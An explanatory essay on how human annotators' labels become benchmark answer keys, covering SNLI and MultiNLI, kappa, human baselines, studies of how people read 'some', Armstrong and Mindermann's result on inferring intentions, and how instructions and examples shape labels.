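# Human labels as ground truth when annotators' intentions are unknown

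## How human answers become the standard for scoring a model

Researchers usually test an AI model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, and score it by the percentage of its answers that match an official answer key. A program sometimes computes the key, but often people supply it. These annotators, who may be paid online workers, students or specialists, read each question and record an answer, called a label. The benchmark's designers then combine the labels into one official answer per question.

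Many researchers call the key "ground truth", a term from remote sensing, where it meant a measurement made on the ground rather than read off an image taken from above. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, use it for the true value of whatever a label should capture, and note that this value may be unknown or disputed for a given item. Because the true value isn't available for every item, datasets contain stand-ins for it, and models are always scored against those. The stand-ins are either "gold" labels, often from experts, or "silver" labels, which combine several annotators' answers, though many datasets call these gold too.

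### One item, from instructions to score

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presents a dataset called SNLI and describes it in enough detail to follow a single item from start to finish. The task is to say how a second sentence relates to a first. "Entailment" means the second must be true if the first is true, "contradiction" means it must be false, and "neutral" means it could be either.

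Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the caption of a photo but not the photo. Their instructions were to write three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Each new caption got its first label from the box the worker typed it in. One worker saw the caption "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and wrote "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella" as the caption that might be true.

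About a tenth of the pairs then each received labels from four more workers. An early batch contained random guesses, so the designers deleted them and restricted the job to about 30 trusted workers. The four who labeled the umbrella pair chose neutral, entailment, contradiction and neutral.

A label needed three of five votes to enter the answer key, and the writer's own label counted as one vote. The umbrella pair was entered as neutral only because of the writer's vote, since two of the four people who judged the finished pair had chosen that label. About 2% of pairs had no label with three votes, and Bowman and colleagues left them out of their evaluation.

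A model then reads the two sentences and outputs one of the three labels. It gets a point for "neutral" and nothing for either of the others. One of the simple classifiers in the original paper matched the answer key on 78.2% of test pairs. That figure gives the umbrella pair the same weight as a pair on which all five people agreed, and such pairs made up 58.3% of those validated.

A successor dataset, MultiNLI, kept the majority-of-five rule and added an incentive. According to *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), the designers labelled one percent of the validation items themselves and paid workers a $1 bonus for each match. They did this to encourage careful work, but the bonus also gave workers a reason to guess what the designers thought rather than report their own judgement.

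Some answer keys that appear to be human are partly produced by models. In the code-quality benchmark of *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), people scored 15 of 54 code directories. The other 39 scores came from a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the human scores on average. The paper explicitly avoids calling the result "expert human labels".

### Three things a key may stand for

An answer key may represent facts about the world, the answers its designers intended, or what people would say. The file is a column of answers in all three cases, but a model's mismatch with the key means something different in each.

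Take the fact first. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use the example of annotators marking claims as true, false or unverifiable, one claim being that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth. The right answer does not depend on who is labelling. Annotators serve here as imperfect instruments, and Chew and colleagues model each recorded label as a sum:

label = true answer + difficulty of the item + habits of the annotator + circumstances of the moment

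Someone without medical knowledge may misjudge a claim about vitamin D every time (a habit), while someone tired may judge a claim about Venus correctly once and incorrectly the next time (a circumstance). By the same logic, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends a program or one careful person for objective features, and several raters for subjective ones such as harmfulness or tone.

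An answer key can be wrong even about matters of fact. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), which argues that people construct every ground truth, describes a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars. The catalogue's makers counted a crater as fresh only if they had one image from before the impact and one from after. A fresh crater without both images was probably recorded as not fresh, in which case a model that correctly classified it as fresh would lose a point.

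Other items have no correct label until the designers make a decision. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair in which one sentence reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they must describe the same event, and are neutral if they may describe different events. Neither policy works for every pair. For example, if both sentences must describe one event, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts a sentence about having a sandwich for lunch. SNLI's designers tied both sentences to one photo, and that choice makes "contradiction" the correct label for the boats.

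The intended answer can also differ from the factually correct one. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares ways of using a model to grade answers against a reference text. One test answer correctly gives December 6, 1865 as the date on which the US ratified the 13th Amendment. The key marked it as only partly supported because the reference also covered the amendment's passage. When the paper's author labelled 60 test answers by hand, 51 labels matched the key, and the other nine answers were all correct but incomplete. Both sets of labels are defensible, yet switching from the key to the hand labels reversed the ranking of two grading methods with every judge model. A sample of 60 answers labelled by one person is not enough to establish how often such reversals occur.

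The remaining kind of answer key is a survey. *ProtoQA* (2020) took its questions from the American game show *Family Feud*, where contestants earn points for giving answers that many people gave. Its evaluation set has 15,400 human judgments on 154 questions, about a hundred for each. An answer counts as right because it is common, so a widely shared mistake would score well, while a true answer that nobody surveyed thought of scores nothing.

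Many datasets fall between these cases. SNLI's key combines the writer's intention (the box the writer used) with a survey (the four later votes), and it differs from the writer's label on 6.8% of validated pairs. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) collected five new labels for each of 225 SNLI pairs originally labelled neutral. The new majority chose entailment on 31 of them, or about 14%. That rate should not be applied to SNLI as a whole, because the researchers picked pairs that had received a spread of answers in an earlier relabelling with the photos. It is still hard to say which label is wrong on those 31 pairs, because that depends on whether the key is meant to record what the writer intended, which favours the old label, or what readers would say, which may favour the new one.

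Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, go further and reject the assumption of a single truth for most language tasks, because more than one answer is often correct. The second version of Chew and colleagues' model allows for this by giving each annotator their own true answer, as might be the case for whether a remark is hateful. Högberg and colleagues are right that every key involves choices, including the Mars catalogue, but some keys are less open to dispute than others, since the Venus item has one answer once everyone agrees what "closer to the Sun" means.

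### Human answers as key and as baseline

People's answers also serve as a human baseline, which is the score people get on the test, reported next to the model's. The two uses are easy to confuse because in many datasets the answers for both come from similar people doing similar work.

*MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps human answers separate from the labels used for scoring. The benchmark covers spatial relations that survive bending and stretching, such as whether a path is unbroken or a rope is knotted. A program generates each scene and computes the answer from the scene's data. In one task, the program draws a board with openings, some of them only shallow pits, and the test-taker must say how many go all the way through. Five professional annotators also took the test, and Ge and colleagues describe their accuracies as "a human reference and not a source of labels".

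On the benchmark's Easy level, people averaged 94.23% on reasoning questions and 99.87% on planning tasks, in which the test-taker acts step by step. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the 13 models tested, scored 76.33% and 81.87%. The gap varied widely between tasks. People scored 100% on a rope-untangling task and the model scored 18%, but the model was a point ahead on two-dimensional mazes. The comparison is slightly inexact because the annotators worked on the benchmark's previous release. Most of the Easy tasks reuse items from that release's hardest tier, and Ge and colleagues compare people with models by tier, not item by item.

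The answer key is generated without human answers, so people can be marked wrong. On a furniture-assembly task, they scored 83.33%. If the designers had built the key from these annotators' votes, any mistake that most of them shared would have become the official answer. But a generated key has its own conventions, such as counting an opening with a band across its middle as two holes. A person who counts it as one may have seen the board clearly and mean something else by "hole".

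In SNLI, the same labels help set the answer key and are then compared against it. Individual labels match the key 89% of the time, but each was one of the five votes that made the key. The figure therefore measures agreement within the group, with every person partly checked against themselves, rather than an independent human score.

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that read images, and 52 of them give no human baseline. Of the 49 that do, one states a time limit and one states the screen resolution. Such details matter because a baseline records what certain people did under certain conditions, and they may be able to do better. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheet tasks, deliberately omits a human baseline because its pass mark reflects what the work requires, while a human pass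 rate would vary with the modellers' experience, the time they had, and whether anyone reviewed their work first.

### Reliability, validity and Cohen's kappa

Labels are reliable to the extent that repeating the labelling gives the same result, and valid to the extent that they capture what they are supposed to capture. To check reliability, researchers routinely compare labels from different annotators, but they hardly ever compare an annotator's labels with the same annotator's later ones. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers reporting this second check, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

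The simplest check is the share of items on which two annotators agree, but some agreement happens by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information.

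| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Annotators A and B both choose "statement" for 20 of the 100 items and "request" for 50, so their observed agreement is 0.70. A chooses "statement" 30% of the time and B 40%. If each chose at random at those rates, they would agree on "statement" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of items and on "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, for a chance agreement of 0.54. Kappa divides the agreement above chance, 0.70 − 0.54 = 0.16, by the maximum possible, 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, which gives about 0.35. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

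The correction for chance agreement is largest when one label dominates. If 95% of utterances are statements and both annotators label at that rate, they would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed 90% is slightly worse than chance. SNLI's overall kappa, calculated with a version for more than two annotators, is 0.70, and its lowest kappa for a single label is 0.60, for neutral. Researchers often describe ranges of kappa as "moderate" or "substantial", but *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) notes that the cut-offs are not universally accepted.

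Kappa measures only reliability. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as necessary for showing validity but not sufficient, since two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Trying to raise agreement can also reduce validity. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues about a team that was labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes and switched from labelling sentences to longer exchanges to raise agreement. A remark repeated several times within an exchange then counted only once, although repetition increases its effect on a listener.

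### Labelling as measurement

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers from annotation teams. They argue that labelling is a form of measurement and should go through the same stages. They take these stages from *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which treats AI evaluation as a social science problem and draws on a 2001 political science framework by Adcock and Collier. *Position* works through the example of measuring how much of the text a model produces demeans social groups.

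The team first defines the concept by deciding which groups to cover and what counts as demeaning, down to patterns an annotator could spot, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Next, it turns the definition into a labelling procedure by choosing annotators (linguists, members of the groups, or crowdworkers), writing guidelines with examples and counterexamples, running a pilot, and setting a rule for combining the answers. It then applies the procedure to a sample of outputs and, finally, questions the result. A colleague might notice, for instance, that the listed patterns leave out common slurs, a fault in the definition that careful labelling would not fix.

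SNLI was meant to capture whether one sentence follows from another, and its procedure expressed this as whether a caption was "definitely" true of an unseen photo. The questioning stage should check whether annotators understood the task that way, but it tends to leave little record. Nearly all of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees checked whether a sample of labels seemed right, but they did not document or publish what they found.

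People who question a finished dataset usually have only the labels to go on. One annotator marked the umbrella pair as a contradiction, perhaps because they pictured a different costume, misread the sentence, or were hurrying, but SNLI records only the letter C. Unanimous labels are no clearer. One MultiNLI pair says that a museum displays some wax models and then that thousands of people come to see them. All the original labels were neutral. When at least ten new annotators labelled the pair and explained their choices, 73% of the weight went to neutral and 23% to entailment, according to *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023). One person judged what the sentence states and chose neutral because the text gives no visitor numbers. Another judged what is likely to be true and chose entailment because museums generally draw crowds. A model scores a point on this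 pair by answering "neutral", but the answer key doesn't show which question the original annotators were answering, how they reached their answer, or how hard they tried.

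## Why a label does not show what the annotator meant

The labels on the museum pair don't show each annotator's intention, which includes how they read the question, how they reasoned, and what they were trying to do, such as be right or finish quickly. Inferring these intentions from the labels would be useful, but it is difficult because different intentions often lead to the same label.

Bott and Noveck (2004), in *Some utterances are underinformative*, asked people to judge sentences like "Some elephants are mammals". This sentence is a good test case because everyone knows that all elephants are mammals. It is true if "some" means "at least some" and false if "some" means "some but not all".

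The first reading, which allows that all the students passed, is the logical one. The second, that some but not all passed, comes from thinking about why the speaker chose the word. Schwarz's *RSA models of scalar implicature* works through the steps for "Some students passed". A listener who takes words literally starts out thinking it equally likely that all, some but not all, or none of the students passed. "Some" rules out none, leaving the other two equally likely, whereas "all" would leave no doubt. A speaker who knows that everyone passed and wants to be understood will therefore say "all". A more sophisticated listener works this out and concludes from "some" that not everyone passed.

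### Several routes to "true"

Suppose an annotator marks the elephant sentence as true. They may have read "some" as "at least some" and answered honestly. They may have read it as "some but not all" and pressed the wrong key. Or they may be pressing "true" on every item to get paid sooner.

Or they may have skipped the word "some" and judged whether elephants are mammals. Heyman and Schaeken (2015), in *Some Differences in Some*, doubt that this explains their own results. Skipping a word should make people faster on every sentence, but students' speed on the unambiguous sentences didn't predict how they answered the ambiguous ones. This argument is reasonable for the group as a whole, but it doesn't rule out that a few students skipped the word.

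People can also notice that a sentence says too little and accept it anyway, because it is strictly true. Katsos and Bishop (2011), in *Pragmatic tolerance*, argue that a true-or-false question has no single correct answer in such cases. They let children reward a puppet's descriptions with a small, big or huge strawberry, depending on how good each one was. Children at an age when they usually accept uninformative statements as true still gave smaller strawberries for them on average, so they had noticed the problem.

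Annotators who interpret a sentence the same way can still label it differently if their reasoning differs. *Context-Sensitivity and Individual Differences in the Derivation of Scalar Implicature* discusses the sentence "Some dogs have paws", which requires people to search their memory for exceptions. Two annotators might both take "some" to mean "some but not all", but only one of them remembers a dog that lost its paws. That annotator answers "true", as would someone who takes "some" to mean "some and possibly all".

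Researchers usually take "false" as a sign of the "not all" reading of "some" and "true" as a sign of the literal one, as *Social Context Modulates Tolerance for Pragmatic Violations* describes. Jasbi, Waldon and Degen (2019), in *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate*, point out that hardly anyone has tested this assumption. They showed people a card with a cat and a dog on it, along with the guess "There is a cat or a dog on the card". The guess is wrong if "or" means "one but not both". When the only options were "right" and "wrong", 38% of answers were "wrong". A second group could also choose "neither", and there 23% of answers were "wrong" and 11% were "neither". The share of "one but not both" readings in that group is either 23% or 34%, depending on whether the researcher counts "neither" as one of those readings.

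### The same 70% from different annotators

Even if every annotator is honest and knows the facts, two unknowns remain. Let q be the share of annotators who read "some" as "at least some", and let e be the rate of slips, meaning answers that don't match the annotator's own reading. "True" answers come from people with the first reading who don't slip and from people with the second reading who do:

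share answering "true" = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

If 70% of annotators have the first reading and nobody slips, 70% answer "true". If 75% have it and everyone slips a tenth of the time, the share is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.675 + 0.025, which is also 70%. Many other combinations give the same result:

| Slip rate (e) | Share reading "at least some" (q) | Share answering "true" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
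| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

In the last row, all the annotators read the sentence the same way, and every "false" is a mistake. Collecting more labels for the sentence would make the 70% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't help to choose between the rows.

Giving each person many sentences of the same kind does help. Suppose everyone judges 20 sentences and sticks to one reading. In a group that makes no slips, each person answers "true" either 20 times or never. In a group that slips 10% of the time, most people answer "true" around 18 times or around twice. Both groups average 70% "true" answers, but the individual patterns differ.

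Heyman and Schaeken ran a study of this form with Dutch-speaking psychology students, using sentences such as "Some oaks are trees". A statistical model sorted the students into three classes by their patterns of answers. On average, the first class (45% of the students) answered "false" 94% of the time, the second (34%) 5% of the time, and the third (21%) 64% of the time. Students in the third class may have switched between readings, or they may have held the "not all" reading and often made mistakes. Their answers alone don't show which.

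Chew and colleagues make the same point about labelling in general. When a dataset has few annotators and no repeated labels, it is hard to tell whether a label reflects a different reading of the item, a stable habit or a momentary lapse. They recommend having more annotators label the same items and repeating some labels later. Even then, they warn, two annotators who consistently agree may be using the same shortcut, such as judging two sentences by how many words they have in common, rather than interpreting the sentences the same way.

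### Estimating slips from control items

A cheaper option is to mix in control items, which have only one sensible reading. Bott, Bailey and Grodner (2012), in *Distinguishing speed from accuracy in scalar implicatures*, used five kinds:

- "Some elephants are insects" (false)
- "Some elephants are Indian" (true)
- "Some mammals are elephants" (true)
- "All elephants are insects" (false)
- "All elephants are mammals" (true)

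Without the sentence about Indian elephants, someone with the "not all" reading would find that every sentence beginning "Some elephants are" was false, and could answer before reaching the last word. Controls also provide some evidence of an annotator's aims, since someone who always presses "true" will get the false ones wrong. Heyman and Schaeken excluded students who got fewer than 75% of their controls right.

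If annotators miss 10% of the controls, a researcher can set e to 0.10 and conclude from the 70% that q is 0.75. This works only if slips are as common on the elephant sentence as on the controls. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations* (Nakamura, 2025) presents a statistical method for correcting annotators' errors that relies on a similar condition: the errors must be "non-differential", meaning they don't depend on an item's content or its true label. Researchers can test this by labeling a small number of items themselves. They can do that for the tone of a political speech, but they can't supply the correct label for which meaning of "some" an annotator had in mind.

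Researchers can, however, tell people which meaning to use and count how often they slip. Bott and Noveck had 22 people do the task twice, once with each meaning. Noveck and Sperber (2007) report in *The why and how of experimental pragmatics* that about 90% of answers to the elephant-type sentences were correct when "some" meant "some and possibly all", but only about 60% when it meant "some but not all". Accuracy on the controls was always above 80%.

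Bott and colleagues found a smaller gap after training people with feedback on their answers. Their experiment mainly tested time pressure, but at the longest delay participants answered 2.5 seconds after the last word appeared. At that delay, the group using "at least some" got 1.5% of the elephant-type sentences wrong, against 16.5% for the group using "some but not all". The two groups got about 9% and 7% of the controls wrong. An estimate of slips based on the controls would therefore have been too high for the first group and too low for the second.

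Unequal slip rates can make a correction worse than no correction. Suppose that people slip 10% of the time with the "at least some" reading and 40% of the time with the other, as Bott and Noveck's participants did. If the observed rate is 70%, the true share of "at least some" readings, q, is 0.60, since 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.70. A researcher who took the raw 70% as q would be 10 points too high. One who corrected it using controls with a 10% error rate would get 75%, which is 15 points too high.

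Slip rates measured under instructions may not apply to uninstructed annotators either. In another of Bott and Noveck's experiments, people received no guidance on what "some" meant, and about 40% answered "true". If slip rates of 10% and 40% applied to them, q would be zero and all the "true" answers would be mistakes. That is hard to believe, because a third of Heyman and Schaeken's students answered "true" almost every time. It is more likely that people slip more often when they have to use a reading that isn't their own.

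### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Each of these methods adds an assumption about how people get from a reading to an answer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that inferring what a person wants requires some assumption of this kind. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer someone's goals from their behaviour.

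Their model divides a person into two parts. A reward function, R, gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. A planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The result is a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy. The theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

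An annotator who gets every control item right may want to be right and be good at the task. They may instead want to be wrong but always do the opposite of what would achieve that, or want nothing and answer out of habit. All three explanations fit the answers perfectly. Watching the annotator for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer can predict everything the person does.

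One could prefer the simplest explanation of the labels, since an annotator who tries to give wrong labels but always gives correct ones by mistake sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any explanation of a person's behaviour has to generate that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the behaviour's shortest description. Some absurd explanations are almost that short, such as that the person has no desires and just acts this way, or that they want to do exactly what they do. A realistic explanation probably has to be longer, because it must describe the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

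Simplicity also fails to distinguish a person's goals from the opposite goals. Reversing the sign of every value in the reward function leaves the behaviour identical if the planner also reverses the signs before using them. The program with both changes is barely longer than the original.

The elephant sentence has a version of this problem. Replacing q with 1 − q and e with 1 − e leaves the share of "true" answers unchanged, so the 70% is also consistent with 25% of annotators having the "at least some" reading and everyone slipping 90% of the time. This explanation is implausible because people don't usually answer against their own reading, but we can't infer that from the 70%.

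Some of these results are more secure than others. The basic theorem holds without qualification in Armstrong and Mindermann's model. The proofs about simplicity assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that realistic explanations are more complex than absurd ones, and call this a conjecture.

Models of how people interpret "some" run into a similar difficulty. Many of them assume that people choose imperfectly, according to a rule that Schwarz gives as:

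probability of a choice ∝ e^(α × expected utility)

Here e is the mathematical constant, not the slip rate, and α represents how rational the person is. When α is zero, they choose at random, and as α grows, they choose the best option more reliably. Researchers often set α to match people's observed answers. Schwarz calls this "terribly dodgy" because it seems to require knowing people's utilities already. The formula supports this objection because it contains only the product of α and utility, so someone twice as rational who cares half as much would choose each option with the same probability.

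### How far the theorem applies to labels

The theorem applies directly to an annotator's aim, because an aim is a goal. The basic argument also extends to readings, which Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss, because the proof doesn't depend on anything special about goals. For any reading and any set of answers, some conceivable process leads from the reading to the answers.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity applies less well to labels. It assumes that a realistic account of someone's goals and biases is long, but a realistic account of one true-or-false answer can be very short. "They took 'some' to mean 'at least some' and knew that elephants are mammals" is hardly more complicated than the absurd alternatives. Their paper also cites a result about how badly an agent could do by pursuing the wrong reward function. That result concerns the agent's later actions, so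 we can't use it to estimate how many labels researchers misinterpret.

Labels can still reveal something about intentions. The theorem rules out inferring them with no assumptions, but modest assumptions are enough for many labelling tasks. If people slip less than half the time, and equally often on control items and the elephant sentence, then the two sets of answers together determine q. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about goals and planning, combined with enough data, will allow observers to infer the rest. They note that people often agree about what someone else wants, and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Researchers can also ask annotators to explain their answers, but then they have to assume that the explanations are accurate.

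### Predicting answers without intentions

One could reply that intentions don't matter if the goal is only to predict what people will answer. Every row of the table above predicts that 70% will say "true", so there is no need to choose between them. This view suits an answer key that works as a survey, such as ProtoQA's. It also fits a recommendation by Chew and colleagues to compare a model with the spread of labels, instead of a single correct answer, where annotators have several defensible readings. A model that gave "true" a probability of 70% would then match the annotators exactly.

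The reply holds as long as similar people answer under the same conditions. But suppose the instructions change to define "some" as "at least some". If everyone complies and slip rates stay the same, "true" answers rise from 70% to 100% in the group with no slips, but only to 90% in the group with 10% slips. A model that had learned only the original 70% would have no basis for predicting either figure.

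In Bott and Noveck's results, the same answer had different causes. About 40% of answers were "true" when people received no guidance, and about 40% were "true" when people were told that "some" meant "some but not all". The "true" answers in the second case were mistakes, but many in the first were probably correct on the annotator's own reading. When people were told that "some" meant "some and possibly all", about 90% of answers were "true". Someone who saw only the two 40% figures might have concluded that instructions make no difference.

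Answers can also shift when nobody defines the key word. Noveck and Sperber describe an experiment in which adults could work out that a covered box must contain a parrot. When they then judged the statement "There might be a parrot in the box", 35% agreed. In a follow-up, participants first answered practice questions about a similar box, and 75% agreed.

Changing the annotators can matter just as much. In another study that Noveck and Sperber describe, about 87% of children aged eight and ten accepted statements like "Some giraffes have long necks", compared with 41% of adults. Heyman and Schaeken found a large difference even between two groups of first-year students at the same university who judged the same sentences. In the first group, 45% consistently answered "false", compared with 71% in the second. The second group had just completed a reasoning test and two personality questionnaires,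 so the difference may not be entirely due to who was in each group.

Even knowing the first group's readings, a researcher could not have predicted the second group's answers without also knowing how common each reading was among the new students. Heyman and Schaeken found that memory, reasoning scores and ten personality measures did not reliably predict which reading a student would use. Information about intentions is most useful when there is an independent reason to expect a particular change, such as a new instruction.

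Defenders of the prediction-only view could record the instructions and the type of annotator alongside each label, and train a model to predict how answers depend on them. This should work for conditions similar to those in the data, and nobody would have to work out how annotators interpreted the instructions. For an untried instruction, it is likely to be less reliable than an estimate of how people interpret the instruction and how often they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a similar reason for inferring people's goals instead of imitating their behaviour, which is that goals transfer better to new environments.

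They also note that imitation is a poor choice when a system is supposed to outperform people. In the group with 10% slips, one answer in ten is a mistake by the annotators' own standards, and a model that predicts the group's answers perfectly also predicts those mistakes.

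## How instructions, examples and answer options shape labels

Designers can't see how annotators interpret a question, but they control most of the information annotators have for interpreting it. A designer who added a definition of "some" to the elephant sentence would be openly choosing a reading. Worked examples and the list of possible answers can also favour a reading, often without anyone intending it.

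### Asking for a standard or an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to instruct annotators on a task such as marking social media posts as hateful or not hateful. Descriptive instructions call for each annotator's own view, so the labels work like survey responses. Prescriptive instructions set out one standard for annotators to apply, whether or not they agree with it.

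Röttger and colleagues compared the two with 60 British workers on Mechanical Turk, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. They randomly assigned 20 people to each of three sets of instructions:

- The opinion group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?"
- The guidelines group answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. They had a link to detailed guidelines and a request to set their own feelings aside.
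- The short-definition group answered the same question about criteria, but had only a one-sentence definition: the post must be abusive and must target a protected group or its members.

| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made almost no difference. People who had it disagreed about much the same posts as people giving their own opinions, and Röttger and colleagues conclude that the group with the definition was probably giving its own opinions too. A definition in an existing dataset's documentation therefore doesn't show that annotators applied a common standard.

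The detailed guidelines probably explain most of the increase in agreement, but maybe not all of it, since only the group that received them was also asked to set feelings aside. The increase would probably be smaller on ordinary posts, because Röttger and colleagues deliberately chose posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, and many posts are easier to label.

The right instructions depend on how the labels will be used. A company that moderates posts under a written policy needs labels that follow the policy, while a researcher studying attitudes needs people's own views, so labels collected for one purpose may be useless for the other. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of a model that should flag only explicit hatred of sexual minorities. A dataset labelled under loose, descriptive rules can't train this model,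 because the posts labelled hateful would include implicit hatred too.

The two kinds of answer key also call for different scoring. One official answer per post makes sense with a prescriptive key, where a disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. With a descriptive key, a majority vote discards the differences of opinion that the survey was meant to record. Comparing a model with the full spread of labels, as Chew and colleagues recommend, keeps those differences and gives some idea of how many users would accept the model's output.

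That comparison needs many annotators from the right population. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 posts. Most of the datasets they reviewed had three to five labels per post, which is too few to estimate how opinions are split.

Two of the 11 datasets in their review fit neither description. One gave annotators 11 criteria, but left them to decide for themselves what counted as problematic when judging whether a post "uses a *problematic* hashtag". When a model's output differs from such labels, the model may have broken a rule, or its output may just differ from the opinions of three annotators. According to *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022), most hate speech datasets are meant to train models that give a yes-or-no answer, so they should ideally be prescriptive. It adds that experts differ even when applying criminal law.

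### What it means for one sentence to follow from another

Researchers who build inference datasets like SNLI had a similar argument in the 2000s. In formal logic, one sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is. Early designers of inference tests found this definition hard to apply to ordinary text. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) recounts that the designers settled on a looser definition, under which one sentence entails another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true, given common background knowledge.

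The choice matters for the museum pair, which is neutral under the logical definition but could reasonably count as entailment under the looser one.

Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch argued in 2005 for making the looser definition more precise. They wanted it to limit how much world knowledge annotators could use, and to separate what a sentence strictly implies from what a speaker only suggests, as "some" suggests "not all". Manning replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to people without training, and that language systems should learn the inferences people make in practice, including those that speakers only suggest.

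Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe the choice as one between a precise definition that may be impractical and a natural one that may be poorly defined. They say the field never formally settled the question but clearly moved towards the natural definition, which Manning favoured. SNLI and MultiNLI both prioritised natural judgements over rigorous guidelines. SNLI's instructions did use the word "definitely", but a worker could take that to mean "in every possible case" or, as people often use it, "surely".

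Manning's position is attractive if the aim is to build systems that understand people, but it doesn't guarantee a single correct label. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) summarises his standard as what a reasonable, attentive and informed person would plausibly infer. The two people who explained their answers to the museum pair both seem to meet that standard, yet they chose different labels. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski note that a majority vote is appropriate only if people tend to resolve uncertainty in the same way, and they found many pairs on which people don't. *From Disagreement to Understanding* similarly concludes that discarding items on which annotators disagree goes against the task's original purpose.

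Light instructions can also produce disagreement that comes from mistakes rather than legitimate differences. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) concerns phrases such as "started the book", where the reader has to supply an action such as reading or writing. The designers simplified their guidelines for crowdworkers by leaving out complex definitions and unusual cases. The workers disagreed a lot, although usually only one label was correct. Recording the spread of answers wouldn't help here, because much of it consists of mistakes. The paper suggests having workers discuss the items so they can compare the situations they imagined and agree on a label.

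So low agreement on an inference dataset doesn't show which side of the old dispute was right. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) sorts the causes of disagreement into uncertainty in what the sentences mean, gaps in the guidelines, and annotators' behaviour. Stricter definitions can fill the gaps in the guidelines, but they can also force a single answer where the meaning is uncertain, and then annotators agree because of the definition.

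### Examples that narrow the task

Instructions usually include a few worked examples, which can explain a task better than a definition does but can also make it narrower than the designers intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied this narrowing in 14 language benchmarks, most of which test question answering. The crowdworkers wrote the test items as well as labeling them, so the study is mainly about which questions end up in a benchmark and provides only indirect evidence about how examples affect labels.

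Parmar and colleagues read the examples in each set of instructions, looked for repeated phrases of at least two words, merged similar phrases, and kept the most common pattern. One set of instructions was for writing questions about how long events last. All three of its examples began "how long did", so the pattern became "how long" followed by any auxiliary verb, such as "did", "was" or "will". They found this pattern in about 88% of the duration questions in the finished dataset.

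On average, the main pattern appeared in 73% of the instructions' examples and 61% of the items that workers wrote. Workers sometimes used it more than the designers had. In Quoref, a benchmark about working out who or what a phrase refers to, 36% of the examples and 60% of the test questions asked for a name.

Some of this overlap would have happened without the examples. In four of the benchmarks, the pattern is just "what" followed by an auxiliary verb, which is how many English questions begin. A small experiment gives better evidence of the examples' effect. Ten graduate students wrote questions for two of the tasks, with and without seeing examples. "How long" was already common without examples, appearing in 38% of the questions about duration, but its share rose to 68% with them. For the Quoref task, the share of questions asking for a name rose from 8% to 32%.

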